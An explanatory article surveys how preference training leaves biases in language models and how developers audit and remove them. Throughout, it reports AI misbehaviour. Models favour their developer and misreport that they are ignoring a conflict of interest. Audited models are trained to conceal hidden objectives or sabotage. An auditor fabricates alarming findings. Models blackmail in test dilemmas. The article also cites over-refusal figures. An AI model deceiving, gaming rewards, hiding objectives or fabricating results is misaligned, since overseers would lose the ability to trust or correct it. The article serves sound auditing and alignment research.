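The bias also affected which facts a user would see. In another test, a user was considering leaving an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one, and asked only for relevant research papers with short summaries. When the new job was at Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers cited a paper about how employees can make their work more meaningful, compared with 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. The model also described the paper as stronger support for changing jobs when the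 offer came from Anthropic. Each answer could look reasonable on its own, so a user would have little chance of noticing the bias.

Company loyalty is only one kind of value leakage. The researchers also asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an answer on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no donation was at stake, so an unbiased model would give an answer that triggered the donation half the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time. Claude often kept revising its figures until they passed the threshold while insisting that it was ignoring the donation.

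The effects on company questions were mostly small, and the researchers developed most of the tests on Claude, so the results aren't a fair ranking of companies. The cause of the effects is unknown, but Betley and colleagues suggest that Claude may overgeneralise from training on broad values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude discusses the company's mission and Claude's importance to its commercial success, although it also tells Claude not to privilege Anthropic's interests when helping people. OpenAI's equivalent document rules out treating the company's revenue as a goal in itself.

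This evidence does not show that a reward favoured Anthropic or that preference training increased the bias, because the researchers compared finished models rather than versions from before and after each training stage. Hahm and colleagues' experiments show that selecting answers by reward can amplify brand promotion, but they do not show whether this happened to Claude.

### Judges that favour other models

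If AI judges prefer answers from certain models, they can pass that preference on through training. Betley and colleagues asked two coding agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.4, to choose the best of four answers to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all four, but the file randomly labelled them as coming from two Anthropic and two OpenAI models. An unbiased judge would choose each label 25% of the time.

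Claude Code and Codex both favoured answers labelled as coming from more capable models. On ordinary chat questions, each also preferred answers labelled with its own company's stronger model to those labelled with the other company's. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time, while Codex treated these two labels equally. Neither agent mentioned the labels when it reported its choices. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias.

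Favouring a stronger model's label may be a shortcut, since its answers are usually better. The agents' preference for their own companies is harder to explain this way, because it didn't match the capability ratings they gave when asked directly.

This is evidence that judges favour text that they *believe* a particular model wrote. It doesn't show that they prefer machine-written text to human writing, because a model wrote every answer. Testing that would require unlabelled answers of equal quality from people and models. The distinction matters for preference training because developers can hide an author's name more easily than the author's style.

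### The evidence for each bias

A dash marks a finding that none of these studies tested.

| Bias | Models have it | A reward favours it | Preference training increased it | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert bias about AAE speakers | Yes | — | Little change in Llama 3 8B | Pretraining |
| Preference for standard English over AAE in answers | — | Yes for machine translations, mixed for human writing | — | Unknown; AAE is rare in preference data |
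| Lower accuracy on questions in AAE | Yes | — | — | Partly pretraining |
| Agreement with stereotypes | Yes, in small older models | — | Rose, mostly during SFT on winning answers | Possibly a general tendency to agree |
| Left-leaning politics | Yes, in most models tested | Yes, in three open reward models | Unclear; SFT and DPO together made Llama 3.1 8B less partisan | Unknown |
| Favouring the developer's country | Clearest in Qwen 2.5 | — | Rose after pretraining, stage unknown | Unknown |
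| Favouring the developer's company | Yes, in Claude | — | — | Unknown |
| Favouring answers labelled as a stronger model's | Yes, in two coding agents | — | — | Possibly a shortcut |
| Preferring machine-written text to human writing | — | — | — | — |

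## Why such biases go unnoticed and how they are found

Users noticed ChatGPT's references to goblins before OpenAI could explain them. A slight bias in how a model rates job applicants could last much longer before anyone complained. Developers look for such problems through audits, which are systematic searches for unintended traits.

### Why a bias can stay hidden

The people and models that check a model's answers may share its bias. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined a reward model trained on Anthropic's human-labelled comparisons and used GPT-4 Turbo as a second judge. When the reward model agreed with the human label both before and after that training, GPT-4 Turbo also agreed with the label 86% of the time. When the reward model disagreed with the label both times, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the label only 34% of the time. Some of the human labels were probably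 mistaken, but a developer who used GPT-4 Turbo to check this reward model would still have missed many cases where both disagreed with people.

Clear instructions to an AI judge don't always prevent bias. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 12B rank answers by the principles in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The reward function that best matched Gemma's rankings still favoured sycophancy.

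A biased answer can also look reasonable on its own. A woman's job application may deserve a low rating, and only rating the same application under a man's name would show whether her sex affected the rating. Repetition is just as hard to see in a single answer. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a conversation in which ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether to go on, when it could have taken the obvious next step. Asking once would have been polite, but this user told it to stop asking.

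Average scores can hide a bias that appears only with certain prompts. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. Across a broad mix of prompts, putting an answer into a list changed its score by only 0.02 points on average. When users asked how to do an everyday task, a list added 2.30 points, enough to win 91% of comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula.

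Developers also rarely have an unbiased version of the model for comparison. They can compare a new model with its predecessor, but if both flatter users equally often, the comparison shows no change. This is a risk when the new model learned from the old one's answers.

Finally, nobody may have thought to run the right test, as with sycophancy before OpenAI's GPT-4o update. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models were biased towards the styles of particular models and influenced by the order of answers. Earlier researchers had not reported these biases.

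### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether condescending answers have risen from 5% in the old model to 6% in the new one. Two samples will differ somewhat by chance, so the test needs enough answers to distinguish a real rise from luck. The usual formula for the number of answers from each model is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the models don't differ. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, which means that it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. The result is:

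n = 7.85 · 0.1039 / 0.0001 ≈ 8,150

A developer who doesn't know what to look for has to test many traits. With 1,000 traits and no real changes, a 5% threshold would produce about 50 false alarms. The strict Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. That raises z₁ to 4.06 and roughly triples the number of answers needed.

| Old rate | New rate | Answers per model, one trait | Answers per model, 1,000 traits |
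|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 1,300 |
| 5% | 6% | 8,150 | 24,900 |
| 0.01% | 0.0275% | 96,000 | 294,000 |

The last row shows a 175% rise from an assumed starting rate of one answer in 10,000. The first rise OpenAI measured for "goblin" was also 175%.

The same answers can be used to test every trait, but someone still has to check each answer for each trait. Testing 1,000 traits for a rise from 5% to 6% takes about 50 million checks. An AI classifier can do them, but its mistakes make the difference harder to detect. If it recognises 80% of condescending answers and wrongly flags 5% of the others, true rates of 5% and 6% are measured as 8.75% and 9.5%. Detecting that difference takes about 23,000 answers per model, even when testing only one trait.

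### Paired answers

A developer with access to the reward model can test it directly, which usually takes far fewer answers. The developer chooses a suspected trait and a set of prompts, then rewrites answers to make pairs that differ in that trait, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. Averaging the differences in score gives an estimate of the trait's reward advantage.

Wang and colleagues used rewriting models from three companies because a single model might make the same accidental change every time. On 512 varied prompts, bold type raised Skywork's scores by 0.39 points, while emojis lowered them by 2.20. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that keeps a suspected bias only if it passes a paired test in both directions and the reward model's choice contradicts a person's.

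Paired tests can still miss a small advantage. By the odds formula, a lead of about 0.05 points is enough to raise a trait from 5% to 6% at β = 4. The margin of error in the test with 512 prompts was about 0.1 points, so the test could easily have missed a lead that small.

To test a finished model, the developer can change the prompt instead of the answer. Gaebler and colleagues let an AI grader request a new answer to the same prompt with the user's opinion, or details of a person's sex, removed. If the substance of the answer changes, that is evidence of sycophancy or discrimination, but both methods require someone to suspect the trait first.

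### Finding traits without naming them first

*SEAL* was an early step towards a broader search. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, then used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the reward. After the reward model was trained on Anthropic's comparisons, the estimated effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09 points, while that of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The method showed what the reward model had learned about the listed features, but not about any others.

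Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for biases without a list of suspected ones. They took a dataset of comparisons between pairs of answers and converted each answer into numbers that represent its meaning. For each pair, they subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This is a small network that breaks a complicated pattern into simpler components. It learned 32, of which about four applied to any one pair.

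For each component, GPT-5 then read five pairs where the component was strong and described it in words. A second model checked the description on other pairs. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how each trait changed an answer's chance of winning, controlling for length. They applied this method to seven datasets, and the table gives some of the results.

| Source of the comparisons | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate |
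|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| Anthropic's dataset | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Community Alignment, a dataset about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

LMArena users often voted for the answer that complied with a harmful request. A reward model trained on their votes got 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions right, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

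The result for sustainability is easy to misread. Three quarters of the annotators were politically left-leaning or centrist, and the examples suggest that they disliked answers that mentioned sustainability when it was irrelevant. A reward model might still learn to penalise the subject even when it is relevant.

The traits accounted for about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over random guessing, so the remaining third could contain a bias. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, because their method probably can't recognise correctness. Their regression finds associations, and a paired test is needed to establish the cause. If the two answers in every pair have the same political slant, the dataset contains no information about which slant people prefer. A reward model trained on it could still favour one side because of its pretraining.

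Wang and colleagues therefore searched a reward model for biases. They sampled answers to prompts on one topic and had a language model suggest traits that were more common in the high-scoring answers. They tested each trait on paired answers and kept the traits that the reward model favoured most and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured least. A language model then proposed variations on these traits, and the cycle repeated. The remaining traits had to pass further tests on new prompts.

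The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which the final test confirmed. When a user wanted support for a conspiracy theory, Skywork gave higher scores to answers that praised vigilance as responsible scepticism. On requests for help with unethical behaviour, it gave higher scores to answers that described the mistakes that get people caught, and on questions about political figures, to answers with three spaces between words.

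The researchers also followed up a candidate involving made-up quotations. When users asked about events that had never happened, adding plausible false details raised the score by 2.52 points, but Claude preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time.

The search misses some biases because it discards any that Claude shares. It also depends on which answers are sampled first. It found the triple spaces only because one answer happened to contain a typing error, which led to a series of suggestions about typography. In a separate test with artificial biases, the first step worked best when a trait appeared in some but not nearly all of the sampled answers. A bias in the reward may also have no effect on the policy, for example if the bias concerns triple spaces and the policy never writes them during training.

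In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI expressed whole reward models as readable rubrics. One model wrote the rubrics, and an AI judge applied them to pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded the rubrics that best reproduced the reward model's preferences.

They did this for two reward models, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The first rewarded a confident tone, acceptance of the user's premise, and concrete results even when these had minor inaccuracies. The second put more weight on accuracy and avoiding invented details. The two groups had judged different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't come only from their tastes.

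This is useful evidence that a reward based on ordinary users' preferences can favour sycophancy and unearned confidence. But the rubrics for ordinary users agreed with the reward model on only about 76% of new pairs. A rare bias could be hidden in the other 24%, or in a harmless-looking rubric line such as "matches user tone".

### Searching real conversations

Live use exposes a model to situations its developers never imagined. Sheahan's method, which OpenAI published in early 2026, starts with past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow this use of their data. AI judges look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and decide whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. They quote their evidence, and the system groups similar cases into themes.

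Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In one, a user had just felt an earthquake, and ChatGPT repeatedly insisted that there had been no recent earthquake in the area. In another, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted whole rows, causing the user to lose data. The judges also picked up known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 without being told what to expect, which suggests that the themes weren't arbitrary.

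More capable judges did better, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. OpenAI measured this on a test set where problems were more common than in live traffic, which raises the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a judge catches 90% of problems and wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations. About 95% of its flags are correct if half of the conversations contain a problem, but only about 15% are correct if 1% of them do.

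The method works least well for biases that users enjoy. A user who is flattered, or given a forecast tilted towards Anthropic, may leave the conversation happy. Discrimination is also hard to find this way, because each user sees only how the model treats them and not how it treats others. Sheahan reports that the judges sometimes found problems that users seemed not to notice, but the search still began with a change in mood.

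### Comparing a model before and after training

Another approach compares a model's internal activity before and after training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes one such comparison. The researchers ran both versions of a model on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activity from the trained model's and averaged the differences across the texts. They translated these averages into words, and also added amplified copies to the trained model's activity to see what it wrote.

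One of the researchers' models had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. The difference in its activity translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and amplifying it turned a joke about a barista into one about a cat café. They then gave such results to an AI agent and asked it what each of 33 models had learned. The agent identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and specific details over 30 times better.

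This method may be less useful for finding unknown biases after ordinary training. Each of the 33 models had been trained on a single subject, and mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the signal. Preference training covers thousands of subjects at once, so its average effect on internal activity may reveal little about any one of them. The method also requires the model from before training, which outsiders can't get for closed models.

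### Audits of models with planted traits

To test whether an audit works, researchers need to know what it should find. They therefore train a model to have a particular trait and ask auditors to identify it. In 2025, Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a model with a hidden objective. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model had learned to exploit supposed biases of reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this.

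Three of the four teams discovered the objective. In the open replication, based on Llama 3.3 70B, chatting with the model and prompting it in unusual ways revealed almost nothing once the model had learned to conceal its objective. One component of its internal activity responded when it exploited a bias, but the researchers don't know whether an auditor could have worked out the objective from that.

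In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this to 56 models. They planted 14 traits, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained four models for each trait, combining two ways of teaching the trait with two ways of teaching the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was correct.

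| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many answers with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

In the three best tools, a second model wrote a wide range of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than chat. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. Agents sometimes reached the wrong answer even with good evidence. Petri's summaries quite clearly described one model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

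The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned a trait from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing it. The success rate was 22.2% with models that had learned the trait from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it.

Researchers have also tried to train better auditors, but this training can itself teach unintended behaviour. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded Claude Haiku 4.5 for investigations that produced concerning results. It learned to manufacture alarming findings, often by pressuring models into confessions. When they then tried a simple pass-or-fail reward on models with planted traits, the auditor learned to announce conclusions it had not established.

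Training the auditor by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. Half of the training used models with no planted trait, to discourage false alarms. The auditor scored 72.7 for the quality of its audits, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms. It mostly ran controlled experiments, varying the situation and comparing the answers. But this method is itself preference training, so the auditor may have picked up the judge's blind spots.

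### From planted traits to natural ones

There is some evidence that success at finding planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. The same agent also noticed a "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4 that nobody had planted. However, nobody knows how many natural traits it missed, so its success rate on them can't be compared with the seven in ten.

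Planted traits are easier to find than unintended ones for several reasons. Researchers choose traits that they can describe, and check that the model shows them clearly before the audit starts. The auditors also expect to find something. In *AuditBench*, an agent could make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, whereas a developer with ten theories about a real model has no known answer to check them against. Minder and colleagues warn that narrow training may also leave unusually clear traces inside the model.

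Planted traits can be harder to find in one respect, though, because researchers often train the model to hide them. Concealment matters a lot when a model deliberately deceives its developers. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) found in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to openly sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless models. An accidental bias like the goblins is usually not hidden either, but it may be far weaker than sabotage.

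In *AuditBench*, the success rate ranged from 22% to 51% when only the training method differed. Because it varied that much among artificial cases, neither figure is a good predictor of the success rate for a bias that arose by accident in preference training.

Two independent audits of the same real model could give a rough estimate of how many unintended traits both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 traits and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's traits. If it was equally good at finding the rest, its 15 are about half of the total, so there are about 30. Together the teams found 25, so both missed about five. The true number would be higher if both teams tend to overlook the same kinds of trait, as they might if they use the same AI model as their auditor.

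## How developers try to remove an unwanted habit

Once an audit finds an unwanted habit, developers can change the reward behind it, the examples the model learns from, the model's general character, or the instructions it receives in use. Which remedy works depends largely on where the habit came from.

### Rewards with named parts

OpenAI could stop rewarding mentions of goblins by dropping one reward. Most biases are harder to remove because an ordinary reward model produces a single score and has no separate part that a developer could delete to remove, for example, sycophancy. Developers can retrain the reward model on extra comparisons or subtract a penalty from its score for one known trait, but they have to repeat the work for each new trait.

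In September 2026, Gaebler and colleagues described a reward made up of scores for named behaviours. They started from *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its models. Claude Opus 4.7 drew a list of 329 behaviours from this text, such as overstating certainty. A higher score always means more of the behaviour, so excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback are separate items. On a single scale from harsh to soft, the best score would be in the middle, which no single weight could reward.

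An AI judge scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the score for a behaviour and w is its weight. The experiments used 89 of the items, mainly because many of the others rarely came up. To find starting weights, the researchers had a model rank answers by the constitution, then fitted the weights that best reproduced its rankings. They did this separately for Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. The weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma, near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS.

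A developer who sees a positive weight on sycophancy can change it. Gaebler and colleagues also fitted a constrained version, in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights. The rankings still determine the size of each weight.

A weight of zero may not be enough, though. Suppose the weights are 0.2 for sycophancy and 0.3 for warmth, and sycophantic answers score one point higher on both. Their reward advantage is 0.5 points, which at β = 4 raises their share of answers from 5% to 28%. With the sycophancy weight at zero, their warmth still gives them a 0.3-point advantage, and their share rises to 15%. A sycophancy weight of −0.3 would cancel that advantage and keep their share at 5%.

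To test such penalties, the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed pool and trained each model to imitate it. They then asked the model to rate a text out of five after the user had said they liked or disliked it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models. It also worked for arguments, although the training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions. Some difference remained, partly because the judge sometimes rated sycophantic answers as less sycophantic than they were.

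In another experiment, models had to recommend one of two jobs, one held mostly by women and the other mostly by men. The researchers deliberately switched some of the preferences in the training data to favour the stereotypical choice. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias and extended it to film recommendations, while those trained with the named behaviours hardly changed. Their reward included an item for treating comparable people differently, but none for which sex benefits, so no weight could directly reward the stereotype. The bias could still have entered through another item that correlated with it.

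The main weakness is that developers can't adjust the weight of a behaviour that isn't on the list. Few people writing such a list in early 2025 would have thought to include goblins. Choosing the best answer from a fixed pool is also fairly mild optimisation, and Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether a model under stronger pressure would learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### Training less hard

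Developers who can't fix a reward can train the model less strongly on it, by increasing the penalty for drifting from the starting model or by stopping earlier. In the odds formula, training adds βd to the log odds of a trait with reward advantage d, where β is the strength of training. Halving β halves that change for every trait, wanted or unwanted.

The table shows an invented example with three traits that occur independently of each other.

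| β | Accuracy (starts at 50%, leads by 1 point) | Admitting uncertainty (starts at 5%, leads by 0.3) | Flattery (starts at 5%, leads by 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | over 99.9% | 37% | 74% |
| 4 | 98% | 15% | 28% |
| 2 | 88% | 9% | 13% |
| 1 | 73% | 7% | 8% |

Reducing β from 8 to 4 lowers flattery by 46 points and accuracy by less than two, because accuracy was already close to 100%. A developer who tracks only those two measures would miss that the model also admits uncertainty less than half as often. No positive value of β would make it admit uncertainty more often than it flatters, since the reward is higher for flattery. Setting β to 0 only restores the starting model, with any habits it learned from its examples.

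### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

Developers often fail to remove a habit learned from training examples by deleting the ones that show it, as happened in the Gemini experiments. Inoculation prompting keeps those examples but changes their prompts. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained the model with a system prompt that asked for the unwanted trait, then tested it without that prompt.

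In the simplest experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. Both habits carried over to ordinary conversations. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish without that instruction, but it still often wrote in capitals. An instruction about capitals instead suppressed the capitals but not the Spanish.

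The proposed explanation is that an example changes a model less when the model already gives it a high probability. Suppose GPT-4.1 gives a 0.1% probability to answering an English question in Spanish. The loss for that choice is −log(0.001), or 6.9, so training strongly pushes the model towards Spanish in general. If the instruction raises the probability to 95%, the loss is only 0.05 and training changes the model little.

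The method also limited emergent misalignment, in which training on something narrow makes a model misbehave much more widely. Tan and colleagues used three kinds of training data: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes in the arts, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In all three cases, the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. This may also explain why insecure code caused less misbehaviour when the training prompts asked for it for educational purposes, since the request made the bad code unsurprising.

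One objection is that any fixed prompt, whatever it says, can tie what a model learns to that prompt, so the model shows less of the behaviour when the prompt is absent. Researchers who extended seven inoculation experiments found evidence of this. In one, an irrelevant prompt giving the model a chess player's persona partly reduced the misalignment caused by bad medical advice. Inoculation prompts also often suppressed traits that the researchers wanted to keep. Using thousands of different wordings tended to restore these traits, but usually brought back some of the unwanted ones too.

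Tying behaviour to the prompt can't explain the whole effect. Tan and colleagues also tried a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention errors in the code, and it did not prevent the misalignment. How much of the effect comes from this tie to the prompt seems to vary a lot between experiments.

Inoculation doesn't remove the trait completely either. Telling an inoculated model that it writes insecure code could still bring out the wider misalignment, and Tan and colleagues can't fully explain why.

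Their experiments used supervised fine-tuning, but some evidence suggests the idea also works in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a June 2026 OpenAI paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, cites an experiment in which a similar method reduced the misalignment caused by rewarding a model for cheating. By the same reasoning, a prompt that openly asked for goblins might have kept them from spreading beyond the Nerdy personality, but someone would have had to notice the goblins before that training began.

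### Training a better character

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested a remedy that doesn't require developers to find each bad habit first. They listed 15 beneficial traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each with criteria for a good answer, to test these traits in 12 fields such as health and law. These conversations replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run. A control run used the same amount of computing power and only the standard data.

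The model trained on beneficial traits did better than the control on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. Another run used only conversations about health for its 5%, and the resulting model still beat the control on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

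Jagadeesh and colleagues also repeated the training with the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead. This model was not significantly better than the control on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits was better on seven. This is strong evidence that the reward caused the difference.

The training also made the model more cautious, and it refused 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5% for the control. The extra refusals don't explain most of the gains, because the model also did better on questions that both models answered. The average gain was only 3.6 points on the 16 evaluations based on real use of OpenAI's products. The evaluations mostly concern deception, cheating, safety and health, so they offer little evidence about political slant or loyalty to a company. No independent replication seems to have appeared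 yet, and an exact one would be difficult because many of the evaluations are internal to OpenAI.

Anthropic had reported related results a month earlier in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers compared several sets of training examples meant to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from resorting to blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime in fictional dilemmas.

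| Training examples | Size | Misaligned behaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | — | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

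Training the model on examples of good behaviour in situations nearly identical to the test helped surprisingly little. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped much more. Training on the advice conversations worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test, and the model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behaviour.

The researchers warn that training on cases like the test can hide a problem, because the test score improves while behaviour elsewhere may not. After this kind of training, Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations far from the training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training included the newer methods.

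A fix that relies on a faulty reward can easily repeat its faults, which matters particularly for biases that come from preference training. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting the training examples with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, but the result was worse than the 15% they got by having an AI judge remove examples of bad behaviour. They believe the preference model was itself a poor measure of proper conduct in these situations.

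Developers have also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. In one experiment, this reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In another, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Explaining the reasons for a behaviour may help because a model can draw several different lessons from examples alone, as with the red doors in the maze. Anthropic has proposed a training stage based on this idea. The model reads documents that discuss the intended principles and the reasons for them before it sees any examples of good behaviour.

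Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The same caution should apply to sycophancy. If users' ratings keep rewarding flattery, training on principles has to work against that reward.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also cited recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

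The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues' most obvious remedy also generalised poorly and their better ones took many attempts to develop. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement, not a test of those methods, but it came seven months later and drew on experience with newer models. A developer should therefore assume a fix is narrow until it has worked in situations unlike the training examples.

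### Instructions in use

A system prompt takes effect immediately and requires no training. OpenAI used one to limit the damage on the night it decided to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o, and another to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex. Instructions work best when a developer can describe the desired answer precisely, for example as a short paragraph for each side of a political question.

Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how far a prompt can change a model's behaviour on five evaluations of physical and mental health advice.

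| Model | Standard prompt | Prompt asking for careful medical advice | Prompt asking for bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.395 | 0.483 | 0.144 |
| Trained on beneficial traits | 0.455 | 0.548 | 0.336 |

The careful prompt raised the control's score more than training on beneficial traits did. But the harmful prompt lowered the control's score by almost three times as much as the careful prompt had raised it. Under the harmful prompt, the trained model's score fell less than half as much as the control's, so training gave some protection that a prompt alone could not.

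An instruction to avoid a habit leaves the habit in the model. It may reappear when another company builds a product on the same model with its own system prompt. If the model writes training examples for its successor without the instruction, those examples can show the habit too.

To follow the instruction, the model also has to recognise the habit. That is easy with a ban on goblins. It is much harder with an instruction to ignore a conflict of interest, because a model can claim to be ignoring one when it isn't, as Claude did in the donation test. Withholding the information that triggers the bias can be more reliable, as it was for the coding agents that favoured certain models' names.

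### Deciding what the model should do instead

All these remedies require developers to decide which behaviour to remove. That was easy for the goblin habit, though OpenAI still had to allow for users who really were asking about animals.

When researchers agree on a target and can measure it, AI systems can do much of the remaining work. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems that public tests already measured, including deception and sycophancy. The agents devised training methods that significantly reduced all ten and worked on a test they had not trained for. Their best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But people had designed the tests, so they had already decided what counted as a failure.

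Developers can target some biases by comparing a model's responses to two versions of the same request. A job application should get the same rating under a man's name as under a woman's, and people can agree on that without agreeing on what rating it deserves. A poem should get the same rating whether or not the user likes it. This approach is less suited to political questions. Two parties' tax plans differ in substance, so identical assessments would not necessarily be fair.

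Gaebler and colleagues showed how easily a developer can shift a model's politics in a chosen direction. They gradually increased the reward for conservative arguments and reduced the reward for liberal ones by the same amount. All three models moved to the right, including on topics left out of training. By varying these rewards, the researchers could make Gemma and Qwen at least as liberal, or at least as conservative, as any other model they tested.

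They did not constrain these two weights, so the fitted weight on either kind of argument could be positive or negative. They defined neutral as the point where an AI judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, predicted that liberal and conservative Americans would receive an answer equally well. That point depends on how the judge represents Americans' opinions and on the decision to balance those two groups. Gaebler and colleagues note that neither a constitution nor preference data can determine whose values a model should reflect. The companies that train the models currently choose the weights, but Jagadeesh and colleagues think the choice of values should draw on public debate and democratic input.
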